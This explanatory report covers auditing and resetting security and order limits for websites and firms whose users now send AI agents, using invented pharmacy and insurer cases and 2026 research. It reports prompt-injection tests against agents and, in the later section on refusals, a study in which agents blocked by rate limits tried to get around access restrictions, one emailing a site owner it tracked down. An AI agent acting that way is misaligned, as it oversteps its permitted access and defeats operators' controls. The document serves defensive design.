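The pharmacy chain's software locks an account for 15 minutes after ten wrong passwords. The limit of ten came with the software in 2019, and nobody at the chain chose it. Most of the complaints come from customers whose agents kept retrying an old password. These cases are easy to find because each involves many failed logins on one account.

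The auditor then adds up failed logins across all accounts, which nobody had done before. They have risen from 2,000 a day to 9,000, and most of the extra 7,000 are single failures on separate accounts. Someone seems to be trying one stolen or common password on each account, so no single account's count gets near ten. If one guess in a thousand works, the attacker gets into about seven accounts a day, each containing a medical history.

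According to NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, people commonly give agents their own login details, so a correct password doesn't show whether the person or an agent is using it.

The order limit is two packs of sleeping tablets per account per month. The number is sound because a pharmacist based it on what one patient can safely take, but the limit mistakenly counts accounts instead of patients. When the auditor groups orders by delivery address, 43 accounts share four addresses. One address, a care home, has 24 of the accounts. The other 19 accounts received 38 packs at three private addresses. The tablets are equally dangerous whether a person or an agent opened those 19 accounts, and the auditor can't tell which it was.

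A pharmacist reviews each request for prescription medicine. A review takes four minutes, so the pharmacist can do 120 in an eight-hour day. Requests have grown from 80 a day to 130, so the backlog should be growing by ten a day, but the manager's screen shows a steady wait of one day. The auditor asks what happens to requests that wait longer and finds a setting that approves repeat prescriptions automatically after 24 hours. The pharmacy added it in 2021 for the Christmas rush. It now approves about 300 requests a month that no pharmacist has seen, and by keeping the queue short, it hides the shortage of pharmacist time from the manager.

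Even the requests the pharmacist reads may be unreliable. Each comes with a questionnaire about the patient's health and other medicines, and the pharmacy has always assumed that the patient fills it in. The auditor phones 50 recent patients. Nine say an agent completed the form, and three of those forms left out a medicine the patient takes. Of the 41 patients who filled in the form themselves, two left one out. Nine forms are too few to give a reliable error rate for agents, but the results are worrying enough to justify calling several hundred more patients.

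Finally, the pharmacy refunds any order under $25 that a customer reports missing, without investigating. A finance manager set the rule because an investigation costs $15 in staff time and only 1% of customers made a claim. Claims on the 20,000 small orders a month have risen from 200 to 500. At $18 each, refunds now cost $9,000 a month, up from $3,600.

The auditor checks 100 of the claims against the courier's records and finds that 70 of the parcels did go missing, so most of the claims are genuine even though the pattern looks like fraud. Many customers used to not bother claiming for a lost $18 parcel, but their agents now do. If the sample is typical, doubtful claims cost about $2,700 a month. Investigating every claim would cost $15 per claim and save an average of $5.40, so the refund rule still makes sense, although the pharmacy should look for cards with repeated claims.

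The auditor puts the unreviewed prescriptions and the questionnaires first, because a wrong combination of medicines can kill someone. The sleeping tablets come next, then the guessed passwords and the refunds. Fixing the lockouts that caused all 240 complaints comes last.

### Tested methods and plain advice

Two parts of this audit have already been used in practice. Operators run new rules in record-only mode, and Anthropic has planted dangerous prompts to measure testers' attention. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing services that audited their assumptions about human users with services that didn't.

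The closest official advice is in the NIST post, where NIST urges organizations to do a "clear-eyed evaluation" of how they manage identity and access. The post lists practices that agents make more dangerous, including shared passwords, long-lived keys, overly broad access and overreliance on human approval. NIST compares a stream of approval prompts to an attack in which thieves send login requests to a user until the user taps "allow" to make the requests stop.

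NIST based the post on public comments and conversations with industry, so it contains informed opinion rather than test results. The post also recommends comparing current practice with existing standards, but the pharmacy could meet those standards and still count accounts instead of patients.

NIST's more practical work is unfinished and would not yet help the pharmacy much. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to build and demonstrate working examples in NIST's laboratories. They asked, for example, how an agent could prove it is authorized to take a specific action, and how to give it only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. But the project covers agents inside a company and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, which are the ones that visit a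 pharmacy's website.

The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still described the project as planned. NIST is also adapting its general catalog of security controls for AI. In October, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which uses the US government's current term for AI, still listed the versions for agents as proposals.

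Better identification of agents would not complete the audit. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that identifying an agent doesn't settle whether a site should let it in, and a perfectly identified agent could still leave a medicine off the pharmacy's questionnaire.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists the ten most critical risks for AI agents. More than 100 experts and practitioners helped write the list, and OWASP describes it as peer-reviewed. That makes it a good checklist for a company that runs agents, but the pharmacy mostly deals with agents that other people run. When OWASP (2025) released the list, one of its supporters described agents in real use as "still in their early stages", so there had been little chance to test the advice.

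NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate powerful agents. It recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, and defining clear criteria for near-misses, in which an incident was likely but didn't happen. The pharmacy could treat each automatically approved prescription as a near-miss, even if the patient wasn't harmed.

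Safety engineers have been reviewing systems for much longer when operating conditions change. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after the company bypassed a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe without a proper engineering review. US rules now require plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to assess most changes to equipment, chemicals or procedures before making them.

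Such a rule wouldn't have prompted the pharmacy to review anything, because only its customers had changed what they did, by sending agents. The same US rules require plants to update their hazard analysis at least every five years even if nothing has changed. That would be far too slow here, since more than 10 million people set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks. A website would do better to repeat the audit whenever its traffic changes noticeably, for example when failed logins double or far more orders arrive at night.

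## How can a threshold be reset for agents?

An audit like the pharmacy's can show that a limit no longer fits, but someone still has to choose a new one. Suppose an insurance company with 400 claims handlers has for years flagged any login that opens customer records more than 100 times in an hour, so that an analyst can check for data theft. A quarter of the handlers now use AI agents, some running several at once, and the limit triggers about 48 false alarms every working day.

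### Count something close to the harm

The insurer's limit counts how often a login opens a record. An agent may reopen the same record at every step of a task, so it can open 30 records a total of 1,000 times. The harm from a theft depends mainly on how many customers' data the thief gets. The insurer therefore decides to count the distinct records read in a day, with a search that returns 500 records counting as 500. A shop might instead count dollars refunded, and an IT department might count changes that nobody can undo.

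In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) at Perplexity, which makes the Comet agent, tested limits on running totals. Their system takes some limits from the user's request, such as "at most 3 emails". It bases others on past runs of similar tasks, counting the tools and tokens the agent used and the actions that changed data or contacted an outsider.

The researchers tested it on four sets of tasks in which attackers had hidden instructions in material the agent would read. On the hardest set, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it fell to 1.4% or less. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by at most 5 percentage points.

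On one of the four sets, the researchers added the limits one kind at a time:

| Limits in force | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions, from the user's request | 22.4% |
| Plus limits on totals, from the user's request | 9.1% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% |
| Plus totals fitted to past runs | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from limits based on what the user had asked for. The fitted totals also helped, and results were similar whether the researchers set them at the 80th percentile of past use, the 95th or the maximum. In these tests, at least, what the limits counted mattered more than the exact percentile.

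### Give a principal and all its agents one allowance

The insurer adds what a handler reads to what all the handler's agents read. Some AI companies already do something similar. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic sets its rate limits per organization, in requests, tokens read and tokens written per minute.

Keeping one total is harder when agents pass work to other agents. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity system, one agent can give another a permit to spend up to 50 cents. The permit sets a ceiling but keeps no running balance, so ten permits could allow $5 of spending unless other software adds it up. *AESP* (2026) proposes that a sub-agent's spending also count against its parent's budget, which keeps the whole group within the top agent's limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets ceilings on cost, irreversible effects and total damage, and these ceilings can only shrink as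 work passes down the chain.

Even a shared total can fail if a message gets lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a user authorizes two payments:

1. A coordinating agent gives one payment each to workers A and B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A failed and returns A's payment to the shared budget.
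4. B spends it.
5. A's payment goes through after all, which makes three.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping A's payment charged to the budget until there is proof of what happened to it, which can tie up part of the budget permanently. They also prove that agents that lose contact with each other risk overspending if they all keep drawing on one undivided budget, so somebody has to divide it in advance. They tested the method with formal models and small crash experiments, not in a working company. The insurer's problem is easier because every agent reads from the same database, which can keep the count.

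### How fast can an agent safely go?

If a company decides how much harm it can bear, it can turn the earlier formula for harm around to get a hard ceiling:

permitted rate = tolerable loss / (loss per action × response time)

Suppose the insurer could bear to lose 1,000 records.

| Response time | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | About 17 records a second |
| 30 minutes | About one every two seconds |
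| 2.5 hours | One every nine seconds |
| A 60-hour weekend | One every 3.6 minutes |

This calculation doesn't depend on how fast people work. A company that wants its agents to go faster can cut its response time from 30 minutes to one minute, which lets them read 30 times as fast for the same possible loss.

Response time includes the time before anyone notices. If an alarm goes off only after an agent has read 400 records, 600 of the tolerable 1,000 are left. If an analyst then needs another 30 minutes to respond, the agent may read no more than 20 records a minute.

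The threshold should be based on the largest possible loss per action, because a thief will choose the most valuable action available. Suppose a shop can absorb a loss of $5,000 and takes an hour to react. At an average refund of $50, it could allow 100 refunds an hour. But if the largest automatic refund is $500, a thief could claim that amount every time, so the safe limit is 10 an hour. The shop could allow 100 an hour again by capping automatic refunds at $50.

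A ceiling per principal also works only if the attacker controls just one. Someone with ten stolen logins could take 10,000 records, so the insurer needs a second ceiling on the total for all logins. Because honest users share that total, someone has to decide whose work stops when it is reached. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a single budget of expected rule violations for a whole fleet of agents, but leaves open which tasks to stop when it runs out.

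For some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the tolerable loss is zero. The permitted rate is therefore also zero, and a person has to approve each of these actions beforehand.

### Fit the alarm to one false positive budget

The insurer still has to decide when the alarm should go off. It gives the agents their own identities and records four weeks of ordinary work, separating the days when each handler used agents from the days when they didn't. Across all handlers, there are 2,000 days with agents and 6,000 without. In the combined figures, the days without agents would hide much of what the agents do.

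The analysts have time for 80 false alarms in four weeks, or 1% of the 8,000 days. Those 80 have to cover every rule that can flag a handler, because false alarms from separate checks add up, as they did for Srivastava and Paul. The insurer also has rules about unfamiliar devices and night work, so it allots 40 of the false alarms to the record limit. In the recorded weeks, a limit of 400 distinct records a day for each principal would have raised 38.

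The fitted limit might also have been too high to be safe. If honest agents had needed 1,200 records a day, an alarm at that level would have gone off only after a loss the insurer couldn't bear, no matter how quickly the analysts responded. Raising the limit would then be a mistake, and the insurer could instead give agents totals or records with the names removed, or have handlers announce large jobs in advance.

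### Test it on new weeks and new attacks

The company tries both limits on the next four weeks of work and on 100 simulated thefts.

| | Old limit: 100 openings an hour per login | New limit: 400 distinct records a day per principal |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 6,000 days without agents | 60 | 4 |
| False alarms on 2,000 days with agents | 900 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 0.55% |
| Simulated thefts caught, out of 100 | 55 | 74 |

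The new limit catches 30 thefts that the old one missed because the thieves read slowly all day or spread the work over several of a handler's agents. It misses 11 that the old limit caught, all quick thefts of 100 to 400 records. It raises 44 false alarms, slightly over budget, which is common when a limit is applied to data it wasn't fitted to.

Thefts are rare, so most alarms will still be false. If there is one real theft in four weeks, about one alarm in 60 will be real on average, compared with one in 1,750 under the old limit.

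The simulated thefts should include kinds that nobody considered when setting the limit. Canale built a complete detection system that found 61% of attacks in three simulated companies and 57% in three new ones. It found only 17% of attacks whose types had been held back from the tuning.

### What happens past the limit?

When a handler and their agents reach 400 records, the insurer's database alerts an analyst and slows them to 20 records a minute. An agent that legitimately needs 2,000 records gets the remaining 1,600 in 80 minutes. A thief has taken 1,000 records by the time the analyst steps in. A handler who expects a bigger job can get it approved in advance.

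When an agent reaches a fitted limit, Du and colleagues' system holds the action and asks the agent to reconsider whether the task requires it. The system then raises the limit by half, to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same level of activity. After four interruptions the limit is about five times the original, so a limit like this can prompt the agent to reconsider but can't cap the harm it does.

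A refusal can also make an agent look for another way in. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated everyday errors, such as missing files, with no attacker involved. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent took or planned an unsafe action of at least medium severity. In 72 of the runs, a rate limit made a website refuse requests from an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers counted 44 instances in those runs of agents planning, trying or managing to get around access restrictions.

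One agent that kept getting such refusals went through another company's service, found the site owner's résumé, and emailed the owner to ask for the file. Du and colleagues repeated the rate-limit test with a later model, GPT-5.4, and counted only serious unsafe actions that succeeded. These actions occurred in 2 of 18 runs without the limits Du and colleagues had set, and in none of the runs with them.

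A clear refusal may help. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) recommends a standard error code and a stated waiting time. An agent that retries a change should use the same label each time, so that the service doesn't make the change twice. Ending a run after a set number of steps is cruder. In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that it prevented unsafe behavior only when it also cut off much useful work.

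If the limit exists only to protect a busy server, software can adjust it automatically. *HiveMind* (2026) describes software that gradually raises the number of calls agents can make at once while replies are fast, and halves it when replies slow down. This would be a poor defense against theft, because a thief who doesn't slow the database down would get a higher limit.

### Set a date for refitting

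Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations of detection models whose data changed over time. For models that stay fixed between updates, as thresholds usually do, updating on a regular schedule worked better than waiting for a warning sign. On artificial data, scheduled updates gave 8.6 to 16 percentage points more accuracy after sudden or gradual changes. Updates triggered by rising errors mostly responded to noise before the real change, and a statistical test for change tended to miss gradual shifts. Waiting for a warning sign worked better only when the data kept switching between two patterns.

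Regular updates can be expensive, however. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), updating only after a detected change cut the cost by about 73% over nine years and kept most of the accuracy. But refitting a single number takes far less work than retraining a model, so the insurer can do it every three months as well as after any large change in traffic.

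Each refit should include the simulated thefts again, because a low false positive rate doesn't show that a control still works. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), recalibrating and retraining attack detectors kept false positives low, but the detectors found only two of six attacks. Even with refitting, a control may still get worse over time. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that a combined score for precision and fraud caught fell by 24% to 30% over four periods, and that retraining only reduced the decline.

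### When the model behind an agent changes

Agents can start behaving differently even if their owners change nothing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same test on one named version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May and June 2026. A strong effect in May had vanished by June, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar case, where ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behavior reversed within two months under the same model name. Neither test measured how many records an agent reads, but a change that large could easily make a fitted limit wrong.

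*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending an agent whenever its model changes, until the company has built and checked a new baseline. That is reasonable for an agent that moves large sums, but the insurer would have to stop the agents of 100 handlers at once. A website usually can't apply this rule to visitors' agents, because it doesn't know which model they run on.

A method that takes less work, from *RADE* (2026), is to give the old and new versions the same requests and measure how often the outcome differs. If 12 of 200 test jobs now hit the record limit and none did with the old version, the insurer can look at those 12 before letting the new version work on customers' files.

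Limits can also outlive the problem they were meant to solve. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed past mistakes by coding agents on a newer Claude model, with and without the rules added to prevent them. The agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the mistake didn't happen even without the rule. This was one person's project with three runs per condition, but the result is a good reason to record which model a limit was fitted to.

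A new model doesn't make the ceiling outdated. It may read faster or in a different order, but the insurer can still bear to lose only 1,000 records.

### A thief who waits for the refit

Regular refitting gives a patient attacker a way to raise the limit. Suppose a company sets each account's limit 10% above its recent peak, and an attacker always uses the full limit. Monthly refits would raise a limit of 400 records a day to about 1,255 in a year, and weekly refits would raise it to nearly 57,000. More frequent refitting keeps up better with legitimate changes in use, but it also lets an attacker raise the limit faster.

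Slow changes are generally hard to detect. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and tested three kinds of detector. Each had a sharp cutoff below which it classified the corruption as normal variation. Fraud may behave differently, but a detector that compares each day with the recent past is clearly vulnerable to slow changes.

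Bad data can also do lasting damage. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that if a detector keeps old examples to learn from, one corrupted example affects every later update. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that corrupted data can look like an ordinary change and that retraining on it is harmful, so it adds the options of alerting someone or going back to an earlier version. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) look for tampering by comparing a detector's behavior with a separate baseline model's.

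The insurer can apply the same idea by keeping its first baseline and comparing every refit with both that baseline and the previous one. A rise of 8% each quarter compounds to 36% in a year, which is easy to miss when each refit is compared only with the last. A refit also shouldn't raise the ceiling by itself. The ceiling should rise only if a manager accepts a larger loss or shows that the analysts now respond faster.

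The company also needs a limit on the 30-day total, within the same false positive budget. Without one, a thief who takes 399 records a day gets nearly 12,000 in a month and never triggers the daily alarm.

### An agent with no history

When a handler starts using an agent, the agent shares the handler's existing allowance. A new customer at a shop, however, has no record.

Du and colleagues tried to fill this gap by generating artificial requests and fitting limits to how agents handled them. The share of attacks that succeeded changed by less than one percentage point on all four sets of tasks. But on one set, agents that were not under attack completed only 48% of their tasks, down from 80% with limits fitted to real requests. For tasks that match no known category, the system uses its loosest limits, which would be too loose rather than too strict if attackers can make their tasks look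 unfamiliar.

A shop could instead limit a new customer's automatic refunds to a small amount it can afford to lose, such as $50, and raise the limit after a few undisputed orders. A criminal can also place a few honest orders to get a higher limit, so the shop still needs to set a maximum.

### One limit, separate limits or a limit on consequences?

A single limit on behavior is simple and gives nobody a reason to hide whether they are a person or an agent. But if the two behave very differently, the limit suits only one group. In this invented case, the insurer could have raised the limit in its old rule to 1,500 openings an hour. That would also have cut false alarms to about 40, but it would have caught only 20 of the 100 thefts.

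Separate limits let the insurer keep a strict limit for people and set a looser one for agents. They work well where the operator can tell which users are agents, as an employer can. Anthropic, for example, has separate limits for its managed agents. But on the open web, an attacker can pretend to be whichever kind of visitor gets the looser limit.

If identified agents get the stricter limit, even honest ones have a reason to hide. Let *D* be the allowance for an agent that identifies itself, *U* the allowance for a visitor who passes as a person, and *q* the chance that the site recognizes a hidden agent and blocks it. Hiding is worth (1 − *q*) × *U* on average, so identifying itself pays only if

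*D* > (1 − *q*) × *U*

Suppose a site allows people 100 requests and blocks one in ten of the agents that pose as people. An agent then does better by identifying itself only if the site allows it more than 90 requests. If the site allows it 50, the agent does better by hiding unless the site can catch more than half of the agents that hide. A site with weak detection therefore has to give honest agents nearly the same allowance as people if it wants agents to identify themselves.

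A service can give a larger allowance to agents it can identify, as in the tiers that Bandara and colleagues proposed. But an agent's identity has to be hard to fake, or attackers will claim the larger allowance too.

A limit on consequences is based on the harm instead of anyone's habits, so it is the same for everyone. The insurer's ceiling is one example, since losing 1,000 records is equally bad whether a person or an agent takes them. Agents gain nothing by posing as people under such a limit, and it doesn't change when a new model comes out. It can be unfair to an honest user with an unusually large job, so the insurer needs a way to approve those jobs in advance.

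A service can use a limit on consequences only if it can measure the harm in time. A wrong password does no damage by itself, and a false answer on a health questionnaire may hurt someone weeks later. In cases like these, the service still needs limits on behavior, set separately for people and agents where it can tell them apart. Where it can count the money or records at risk, it is better to start with a limit on consequences.
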